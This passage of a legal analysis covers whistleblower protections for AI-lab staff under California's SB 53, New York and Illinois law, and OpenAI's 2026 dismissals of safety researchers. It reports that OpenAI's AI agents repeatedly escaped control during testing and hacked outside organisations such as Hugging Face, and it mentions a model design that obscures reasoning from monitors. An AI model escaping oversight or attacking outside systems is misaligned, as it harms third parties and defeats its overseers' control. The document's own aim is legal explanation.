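A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The act does not define "federal authority", and the Institute doubts that it includes members of Congress. The chapter does not protect public warnings, even about an imminent danger.

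Oddly, section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who tells the Office of Emergency Services about a catastrophic danger, even though that office coordinates the state's response to disasters and companies must send it their own reports of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee who reports a violation of law to the office, because it is a government agency.

A protected report may also result in no action. According to the Institute, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a danger involves no legal violation, and no federal body has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General can share a report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The act exempts these reports from public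 records requests.

### Contracts, the anonymous channel and remedies

SB 53 would have made part of OpenAI's old exit agreement unlawful. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It also may not sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. The ban covers only reports to the permitted recipients, so a company could still ask departing staff for a lifelong promise not to criticise it in public, as long as the contract left them free to go to the Attorney General and the other recipients. Former staff may be in a weaker position, since the definition of a covered employee refers to "an employee" and does not mention them.

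The act also gives staff part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. A large frontier developer must run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report. The signatories' 2024 letter called for a channel that also reached regulators and outside experts, which the act does not require.

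An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a sincere employee with little evidence may therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punishes them. The act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report. If the company opens the channel only to covered employees, it may have only a few people to consider.

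Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing at least once a year. Luskin (2025) counts this requirement and the secure channel among the law's strengths, but otherwise thinks the law falls short on whistleblowers.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can award legal fees if they win. SB 53 also adopts the two-step burden-of-proof rule that Ganz and Koch favour. More unusually, the employee can ask for an injunction while the case is pending. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation will frighten other staff into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. For someone with a large block of shares about to vest, an early order that keeps them in the job could be worth more than damages years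 later.

The financial penalty is small by comparison. Section 1102.5 allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. That is roughly one week of the median pay Ganz and Koch report for Anthropic's engineers. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its transparency duties, not to retaliation. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) also warned lawmakers that the bill did not clearly name a body to enforce the whistleblower provisions. In practice, the main threat to a company is the employee's own lawsuit.

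### How transparency duties create reportable violations

SB 53 may protect more people through its rules for companies than through its whistleblower chapter. A large frontier developer must now write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If it departs from that framework, it breaks state law, and any employee who reports the breach can rely on section 1102.5, whether or not their job involves managing risk. The act expressly preserves that right for employees whom the whistleblower chapter does not cover.

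Other duties have the same effect. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but has only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. An employee who knows that a published summary is false can therefore report a violation even if they cannot estimate how many people the model might harm.

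How far this goes depends largely on what the company chose to promise. The framework must cover a list of subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessments, cybersecurity, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. But the act sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company can write a vague framework that gives staff few promises to check. Bullock and Arnold's warning about rewarding weak policies applies here too, although the required list stops a large developer from having no policy at all. A company can also lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

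According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group claimed in early 2026 that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company had placed in the "high" cybersecurity risk category of its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". An employee who had made the same complaint to the Attorney General could have been protected without proving a violation, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that one had occurred. A close reading of an ambiguous framework might well have been enough to establish reasonable cause.

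### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigations.

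The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. Neither of the cited laws was written with AI in mind, but if they apply to unsafe testing, some of the conduct that AI staff worry about has been unlawful all along, and section 1102.5 protects every employee who reports it.

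An employee can make this argument before any verdict, because section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe in a violation. It is hard to call a belief unreasonable when the state's attorney general has stated the same belief in a court filing. The argument would be strongest for someone who sees what Bonta describes at OpenAI: a model with strong hacking skills, repeated escapes that managers ignore, and public assurances that testing is under control.

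The argument becomes weaker the further the facts are from that case. Bonta sued after real attacks on outside organisations, so his public nuisance theory may not cover a test that has affected nobody. He also claims that OpenAI misled the public, which would not apply to a company that made no assurances. An employer could also make an argument that might persuade a court: if any dangerous practice were "unfair" and therefore a violation, section 1102.5 would already protect most reports of danger, and the legislature would have had little reason to write SB 53's narrow definition.

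Whether a belief was reasonable depends on what the employee knew when they spoke, so a complaint filed in November cannot have informed a warning given in June. If a judge later rejects Bonta's theory, employees who report after that ruling will find the theory harder to rely on. For now, the suit gives staff a credible argument in cases that resemble OpenAI's, but that argument could fail.

### The late amendments and the case for a narrow law

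SB 53 protected more people until a few days before the legislative session ended. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 version describes protection for "employees and contractors" of large developers. By September 5 the bill protected only covered employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts had also included board members and corporate officers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the outlet that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

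The September 2 summary lists two protected subjects: critical risks, and false or misleading statements about how the company manages them. The enacted law replaced the second with any violation of the transparency act, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

Critics think the result gives staff a false sense of safety. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, objected to the smaller group of protected people. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. That overstates the standard, since the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof, but the same worry might well deter a cautious person.

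Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower text. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had reasonable concerns about trade secrets. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, objected to an earlier version, arguing that its definition of catastrophic risk was vague and left too much to the subjective judgement of whistleblowers and regulators.

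The trade secret concern is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, as SB 53 already does, but not who may make one. An engineer outside the safety team who goes to the Attorney General reveals no more to competitors than a covered employee would. Gandhi's point about numbers is stronger, because a larger group would probably send in more weak complaints, which companies would have to answer. But the reasonable-cause requirement should already deny protection to the weakest of these.

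SB 53 protects AI workers in California who report practices that may be legal, and Wiener can fairly claim that this protection was new for them. He also said that he knew of no earlier law that protected such reports, but the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways had done so for years. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* nonetheless calls California's imperfect law the "high-water mark" among the states. That description is easier to defend for the law's anonymous reporting channel than for its definition of danger, because New York protects reports of much smaller dangers.

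### The first year

Little is publicly known about how staff have used the new chapter. The Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date, so there was no official count in early December 2026. No court appears to have published a ruling by then on who is a covered employee.

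When the report arrives, it will give only a partial picture, because it need not include complaints that stayed inside a company, disclosures to federal authorities, or reports by other employees under section 1102.5. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, that staff use the internal channel, or that staff are afraid to report at all.

### The four warnings in California

Suppose that all four employees work in California for a large frontier developer.

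The **explosives warning** is probably unprotected. The tester is very likely a covered employee, but the first pathway does not include conventional explosives among its weapons. The second pathway does not fit because a human attacker would be in charge and the model has not evaded anyone's control. The number of people the bomb could kill makes no difference. Section 1102.5 helps only if the tester can point to a law that the release broke, and the company's framework only has to cover catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. The tester could try Bonta's public nuisance theory, but his case concerns unsafe testing and attacks by the company's own agents, which are quite different from a model helping a bomber.

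The **cut-testing warning** also fails on its basic facts. The engineer went to a suitable person, since a senior executive has authority over them, but an unpublished promise is not a law, and a missing test shows only that nobody has checked whether the model is dangerous. The engineer would be much safer if the published framework also required the test, or if the company later described its shortened testing as complete in the model's transparency report, because either could be a violation that any employee may report. An engineer in this position would do well to read the framework before writing to the executive.

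The **open-internet warning** may or may not be protected under SB 53. Agents that keep reaching the internet against their developer's wishes plausibly fit the third pathway, evading control. But the red-teamer also needs reasonable cause to believe that one incident could injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That is arguable for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but not for a weaker one. The red-teamer can also rely on section 1102.5 if the published framework promises containment that the company has not provided, or if a court accepts that Bonta's suit made it reasonable to think such testing unlawful. Giving the warning in a routine report to a manager does not prevent protection under that section.

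The **broken-framework warning** is protected. The framework is public, state law requires the company to follow it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The compliance officer could rely on section 1102.5 even if a court decided they were not a covered employee. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has no duty to publish or follow a framework, so a report that it had ignored a voluntary one would need to involve some other violation to be protected, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk.

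## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and the problem of proof

An employee whose warning falls within California's statutes still has to show that the employer acted against them because of it. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. It is unclear whether any of them made a protected disclosure. If one did, a court would still have to determine why OpenAI dismissed that person.

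### What the two sides agree on

Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. OpenAI also gave access to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the two groups had access for six days. OpenAI had therefore approved at least some contact between its staff and outside evaluators.

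The two sides also agree on policy, at least in public. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring, honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

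### What they dispute

In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking the company's trust. It later told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This leaves open whether the work with the evaluators was itself one of the violations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details of any violation.

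More is known about the investigation, mostly from Wall Street Journal reporting, which *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises. In early September, the news site The Information described a design behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the researchers' chats with Greenblatt.

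The researchers deny that they leaked their concerns to The Information or gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each reports a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says he heard in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The joint letter describes him as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material.
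- Wang says the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the account for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove her access but it had not done so. In an opinion piece written with two colleagues, Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that by her account she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes.

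These explanations do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since a "pattern of misconduct" could consist of different breaches by different people. But Korbak's account conflicts with OpenAI's statement to Forlini, which did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on October 29. They asked him to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer such a letter. California's Attorney General sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of the dismissals, but Nolan says it concerns cybersecurity incidents rather than the treatment of staff.

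No lawsuit, settlement or official finding about the dismissals appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about the strength of any claim, because employees generally have a year to complain to California's Labor Commissioner and three years to sue under section 1102.5, and settlements are often private.

### An evaluator is not on the list of recipients

If California law applies to the three, their contact with METR and Greenblatt is probably the least protected thing they did. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. A lawyer could argue that METR resembled an internal investigator because it was investigating on OpenAI's behalf, but section 1102.5 refers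 to another *employee* with authority to investigate, and METR was useful to OpenAI because it was independent.

Bullock also thinks the law probably should not protect such disclosures. There is a good case for that view, because a private organisation need not follow the secrecy rules that bind a public agency, and an employee could call any sympathetic researcher an evaluator. But a company that brings in evaluators controls what they see, and its staff are the people who could tell them what is missing. OpenAI had just promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but that promise doesn't add anyone to the statutory list.

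A narrower rule could meet much of Bullock's objection. If a company engages an evaluator who agrees to keep its secrets, the rule would protect what employees tell that evaluator about the subject of the engagement. Korbak's conversations with METR might qualify. Private chats with Greenblatt would qualify only if he was part of the work OpenAI had authorised.

Under the present statutes, the most useful fact would be whether any of the three had raised the same concern with a manager or an agency, because such a report could be a protected disclosure even if the conversation with METR was not. OpenAI's expectations about what the researchers would do next would also matter, since section 1102.5 covers reports that an employer expects as well as those already made. If an investigator had written in an internal message that he or she was worried one of the three might go to the Attorney General,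 that message could support a claim even if none of them had gone.

### When the warning is part of the job

Korbak's best answer to the charge of mishandling information is that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. In some legal systems, that answer could damage a whistleblower claim, because courts may treat speech required by a job as ordinary work. The best-known American example is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which a prosecutor said his office punished him after he wrote a memo questioning a search warrant. The US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

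That ruling does not govern private employees' claims under whistleblower statutes, but its reasoning appeals to employers generally. A safety tester may send a manager dozens of critical reports a year. If every one counted as whistleblowing, the company could hardly dismiss the tester for poor work without facing a claim. But excluding these reports would give people paid to find dangers less protection than a colleague who found one by accident.

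Section 1102.5 explicitly covers reports made as part of the job. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can be a disclosure under the statute even if the recipient already knew the information, so an AI company cannot defeat a claim just by showing that managers had heard about the problem from someone else.

The job-duties wording does not make every work conversation a protected disclosure. A researcher who sends an evaluator even an alarming log of what some AI agents did has not, by doing so, reported that anyone broke the law, but would be reporting a suspected violation by telling a manager that the company is withholding logs its published framework promises to share. To decide whether any of the three reported a suspected violation, a court would need to see what they wrote to their managers and what they believed when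 they wrote it.

According to Koch, Balesni, for example, worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. That work would probably fall outside section 1102.5 because it was a campaign for better policy. If he also told an executive that a model's design broke the monitoring promises in OpenAI's published framework, he might have made a protected disclosure, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework.

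The same uncertainty applies to an earlier warning at OpenAI. The lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two employees who told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Section 1102.5 would have protected those employees only if they had reason to think the poor monitoring was unlawful as well as dangerous.

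### Confidentiality as the employer's reason

OpenAI says it dismissed the three because of how they handled information, and section 1102.5's exemption for trade secret rules might support that reason. The argument also depends on who received the information. If a researcher sends the Attorney General a document showing a suspected violation, the law protects the disclosure itself, so the company would struggle to present it as a separate reason for dismissal, though it might still object to unrelated secrets in the document. If the researcher sends the same document to a friend at a safety organisation, no California statute protects the disclosure, and it may be a lawful reason for dismissal.

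A court would also need to know what the three shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which sounds more like a trade secret than a test result does. The researchers say they shared nothing confidential. Disappearing messages make this hard to settle, because both sides may be unable to show what a deleted message contained. Many people turn them on for privacy, so using them is not in itself evidence of a leak.

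OpenAI's written policy and how the company applied it would also matter. OpenAI would have a stronger case if the policy required approval before any outside contact and the three dismissed researchers did not seek it. Evidence that managers knew about the conversations and let them continue, or that colleagues had similar conversations and kept their jobs, would help the researchers. One possible comparison is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His dismissal could suggest that OpenAI enforces its rules consistently, or that it enforces them selectively against people who talk to outsiders about safety. Telling which would require knowing how OpenAI treated other leaks.

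Phone checks also endanger whistleblowers, because an employer looking for a leak to a journalist may find an employee's messages to a regulator. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages, but allows requests that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee who refuses to hand over a phone in order to stay anonymous may look guilty.

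### How an employee proves retaliation in California

Most employees in California work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. If Korbak received nothing in writing, that was not unlawful in itself. An employee who sues can demand the company's internal messages and question its managers under oath, which may be the employee's first chance to find out the reason for the dismissal.

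Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code applies the two-step rule that Ganz and Koch favour. The employee must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that a protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The employer's defence must rest on legitimate, independent reasons for the dismissal, and the employer must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", which in California means showing that it is highly probable.

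The state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees do not also have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false. In a case like OpenAI's, a researcher could therefore admit breaking a confidentiality rule and still win, if a protected disclosure also influenced the decision and the company could not show that it would have dismissed them for the breach alone. But employers can meet the higher standard. Later in 2022, in *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*, a state appeals court let a county win without a trial because it had strong evidence that it would have removed the employee anyway for insubordination and dishonesty.

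SB 497, in force since 2024, also creates a presumption in favour of the employee's claim if the employer retaliates within 90 days of the protected activity. The employer has to rebut this presumption, but the act does not specify how much evidence that takes. An employer may only need to produce evidence of another reason, after which the employee must prove the connection between the protected activity and the retaliation in the usual way.

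The presumption may not apply to everyone who relies on SB 53. SB 497 put it in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers conduct protected by the chapter that contains section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in a separate chapter. An employee who reports a catastrophic danger rather than a violation gets the same two-step test, but on a plain reading may not get the presumption.

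### A dated example

The compliance officer in the broken-framework warning has clearly made a protected disclosure in California, so only the employer's reason is in doubt. Suppose that events run as follows:

- **February 10, 2026:** The officer emails test logs to a personal account, against company policy. Nobody notices.
- **March 2:** The officer tells the Attorney General that the company is not following its published framework.
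- **April 6:** A vice-president learns of the report.
- **April 20:** The vice-president asks the security team to search the officer's account, and it finds the February email.
- **May 12:** The company dismisses the officer and gives the email as its reason.

The dismissal comes 71 days after the report, so the presumption applies. It would not have applied to a dismissal after May 31. The company answers with the February email, and a court might find that this rebuts the presumption. If it does, the officer must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The officer has good evidence of this, because the search began at the vice-president's request, two weeks after the vice-president learned of the report.

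The company now has to prove that it would have dismissed the officer for the email alone. It might succeed if it had dismissed every other employee it caught sending logs home, but it would probably fail if it had only warned them, even though the officer did break the rule.

If the company had waited until June 15, 105 days after the report, the officer would lose the presumption but could still use the same evidence. A second protected report on April 30 would probably start a new 90-day period. If the security team had found the email in a routine check, and the manager who dismissed the officer knew nothing about the report, the officer would have little evidence connecting the dismissal to the report.

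For dismissals on October 1, 2026, the 90-day period begins on July 3 and includes the Hugging Face attack and METR's investigation. Any of the three who made a protected disclosure in that period could therefore start with the presumption. OpenAI could answer that its inquiry began with a news article, not with any internal warning. The researchers could then ask why the inquiry came to focus on them. The most helpful records would show who decided whom to investigate, what those decision-makers knew about the researchers' safety work, and how OpenAI treated others who had access to the same information.

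### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product was AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

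The timing could bring her within the 90-day presumption, but only if she had made a protected disclosure. Telling a senior manager that the product would expose children to material in breach of the law could count as one under section 1102.5, but opposing a lawful product on ethical grounds would not. It also matters when the colleague complained, because a complaint made before she objected to the launch would help OpenAI, while one that managers sought out afterwards would help her.

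Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation. California law is slightly more favorable to employees than that suggests. If an executive showed that a protected disclosure had contributed to her dismissal, the company would bear the heavier burden of proof. But to show that, she would first have to sue and obtain the messages in which managers discussed her.

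## New York and Illinois: protection for reports of danger

When no law has been broken, California's SB 53 protects AI employees who report a danger only if it is catastrophic. New York and Illinois protect reports of much smaller dangers. Their general whistleblower laws apply to workers in every industry and cover a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law.

New York and Illinois both have the danger standard in their statutes, but commentators disagree about which states use it. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. Ganz and Koch say "only a few states" use the danger standard, while the Institute for Law & AI quotes the Illinois version. Both versions are recent, which may explain some of the disagreement.

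### New York Labor Law section 740

Until 2022, section 740 gave little protection to someone who reported a danger that broke no law. The old text, reproduced by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, covered safety reports only if the employer had broken a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger. An employee who was honestly mistaken about the law was not protected. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), New York's Appellate Division upheld a judgment for the employer and said that a claim required "proof of an actual violation". The legislature later separated the two grounds, effective January 26, 2022, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees Expand in New York*. Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation* confirms that a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger is now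 enough.

The current section, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, applies to reports about "an activity, policy or practice of the employer", whether or not reporting was part of the worker's job. It also protects workers who refuse to take part in a dangerous practice. It covers former employees and independent contractors who have no employees of their own, so a freelance model tester has protection that California's general statute does not offer.

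Workers may report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes members of Congress and state legislatures, courts, police and government agencies at every level. The term does not include journalists or private evaluators.

The main trap is that a worker who goes to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. California has no such rule. New York waives it in five situations:

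- the danger is imminent and serious;
- the worker reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or otherwise conceal the practice;
- the practice could endanger a child's welfare;
- the worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm;
- the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The last of these will often help AI safety staff, because their test results usually go to managers anyway. But the worker's belief about what the supervisor knows and intends must at least be reasonable, and an employer can reply that it was still considering the results.

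A worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and "other remuneration", which plausibly includes equity. It can also order a penalty of up to $10,000 and punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation. If the claim had no basis in law or fact, the court can make the worker pay the employer's legal fees.

Retaliation may be harder to prove in New York than in California. Section 740 has no 90-day presumption and does not require the employer to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. The employer has a defence if it acted on "grounds other than" the report, and the section has no rule for cases where it had both a lawful and an unlawful reason.

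### The Illinois Whistleblower Act

Illinois added its danger standard through *Public Act 103-0867*, which took effect on January 1, 2025. The act also extended protection to reports made inside a company and replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief". Terracol advises against the new wording, but that wording does not expressly require the belief to be reasonable, which could help an employee whose technical judgement looks odd to a judge.

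The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* protects reports of danger to "employees, public health, or safety". Employees can report to a government or law enforcement agency without telling the employer first, or report internally to a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member.

The act also covers disclosures to an unusual fourth recipient, a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if the employer learns of the disclosure from that supervisor. The provision is clumsily drafted, but it could cover an employee who raises a danger with the head of an outside evaluation team contracted by the lab. None of the California provisions at issue in the OpenAI dismissals covers such a conversation.

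Illinois gives contractors less protection than New York does. Under the Illinois act, anyone an employer permits to work is an employee unless they pass a three-part test of independence. Someone who runs an established business testing models for several labs, unsupervised and from a home office, would probably pass the test and lose protection. The act also omits New York's wording about job duties, so an employer could argue that a tester's routine report is not protected.

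The remedies in Illinois are otherwise strong. An employee can recover "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", up to $10,000 in further damages and a $10,000 penalty. The state's Attorney General can investigate and sue, and retaliation is a criminal misdemeanour. An employer has a defence only if it acted "solely" on grounds other than the report, so on a plain reading the defence fails if the report played any part in the dismissal.

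Two other sections still apply only to violations of law. Section 10 forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting violations to the government, and section 20 protects employees who refuse to break the law. An Illinois engineer who refuses to help release a dangerous model therefore has weaker protection than one who reports it, while New York protects both.

### What courts make of "substantial and specific"

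Neither state's statute defines "substantial and specific danger." New York decisions from before 2022 still help interpret the phrase because the legislature kept it, but they are no longer a guide to whether the worker must prove a violation. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services* (FindLaw), a worker alleged that the employer had repeatedly failed to carry out federally required checks on whether job applicants could legally work. A New York appeals court held that this created no substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Breaking a law does not by itself create such a danger, although the worker might now have a claim on the separate ground of a suspected violation.

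Employers now have more reason to dispute the worker's belief. In *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a New York trial court case, the employer argued that the worker could not show a reasonable belief that it had broken any law. An AI company could make the same argument about danger and call its own experts to testify that the test results were unremarkable.

The fullest guidance comes from the federal statute that protects government employees, which uses the same phrase. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) concerned the head of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that too few officers were on patrol. The federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It would not protect a warning about harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions, and it treated near-term harm as more "specific"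 than distant harm. In 2010 the court accepted that her warning about traffic accidents on an under-patrolled parkway met the standard. State courts need not follow *Chambers*, but lawyers on both sides have good reason to cite it.

A severe but uncertain risk can pass this test if the worker can explain how the harm would happen. Suppose a released model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent in one out of 200 attempts. An attacker can try 200 times, so the danger is not speculative even though the rate is low.

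A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance that some future model will escape human control is in a much weaker position, because *Chambers* treats likelihood and severity as separate questions. A very large possible harm may not make up for a low probability, even though many people who work on AI safety would multiply that probability by the number of possible deaths and conclude that the danger is enormous.

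Reports of risks that are years away raise the same difficulty, and the worker must also connect the risks to something the employer is doing. Jacob Coxon's general warning about the race to build AI, for example, would probably not be protected. A researcher could make a stronger claim by reporting a present decision, such as training a model whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and explaining what could go wrong once the company starts using it. A court might still want to know roughly when the harm could occur.

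Reports of financial harm may also lack protection. SB 53 covers property damage above $1 billion, but New York's standard mentions only public health and safety. A report about a model that could empty thousands of bank accounts might therefore fall outside it, unless the employee could also show a risk to people or identify a broken law. The Illinois wording is slightly more open to argument because it lists "safety" on its own.

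### Why New York's AI law has no whistleblower section

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) protected employees who told the company or the Attorney General about a substantial risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law" and covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

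The New York State Senate's later text of the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, which legislators passed in June 2025, already lacked this section, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, believed that the state's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

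Section 740 protects reports of far smaller dangers than the deleted section did, and it covers many contractors, so "most" is fair. But the deletion left unpaid advisers worse off, along with employees who wanted to go to the Attorney General without telling a supervisor first. The deleted section also said that a developer could not "prevent" an employee from reporting, which would have limited NDAs. Section 740 forbids retaliation but does not expressly cancel a contract that requires silence. New York also has no equivalent of the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires.

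The final law still helps whistleblowers indirectly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anyone covered by section 740 can report a breach of these duties as a violation of law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will accept incident reports from the public, but an employee who uses it without first telling a supervisor could lose protection under section 740.

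### What Illinois's SB 315 adds

Illinois, by contrast, largely copied California's whistleblower chapter in SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same narrow group of "covered employees", the same catastrophic-risk threshold and the same anonymous channel. It improves on California's SB 53 by letting covered employees report a catastrophic danger to the state's emergency management agency, whose California equivalent SB 53 does not list.

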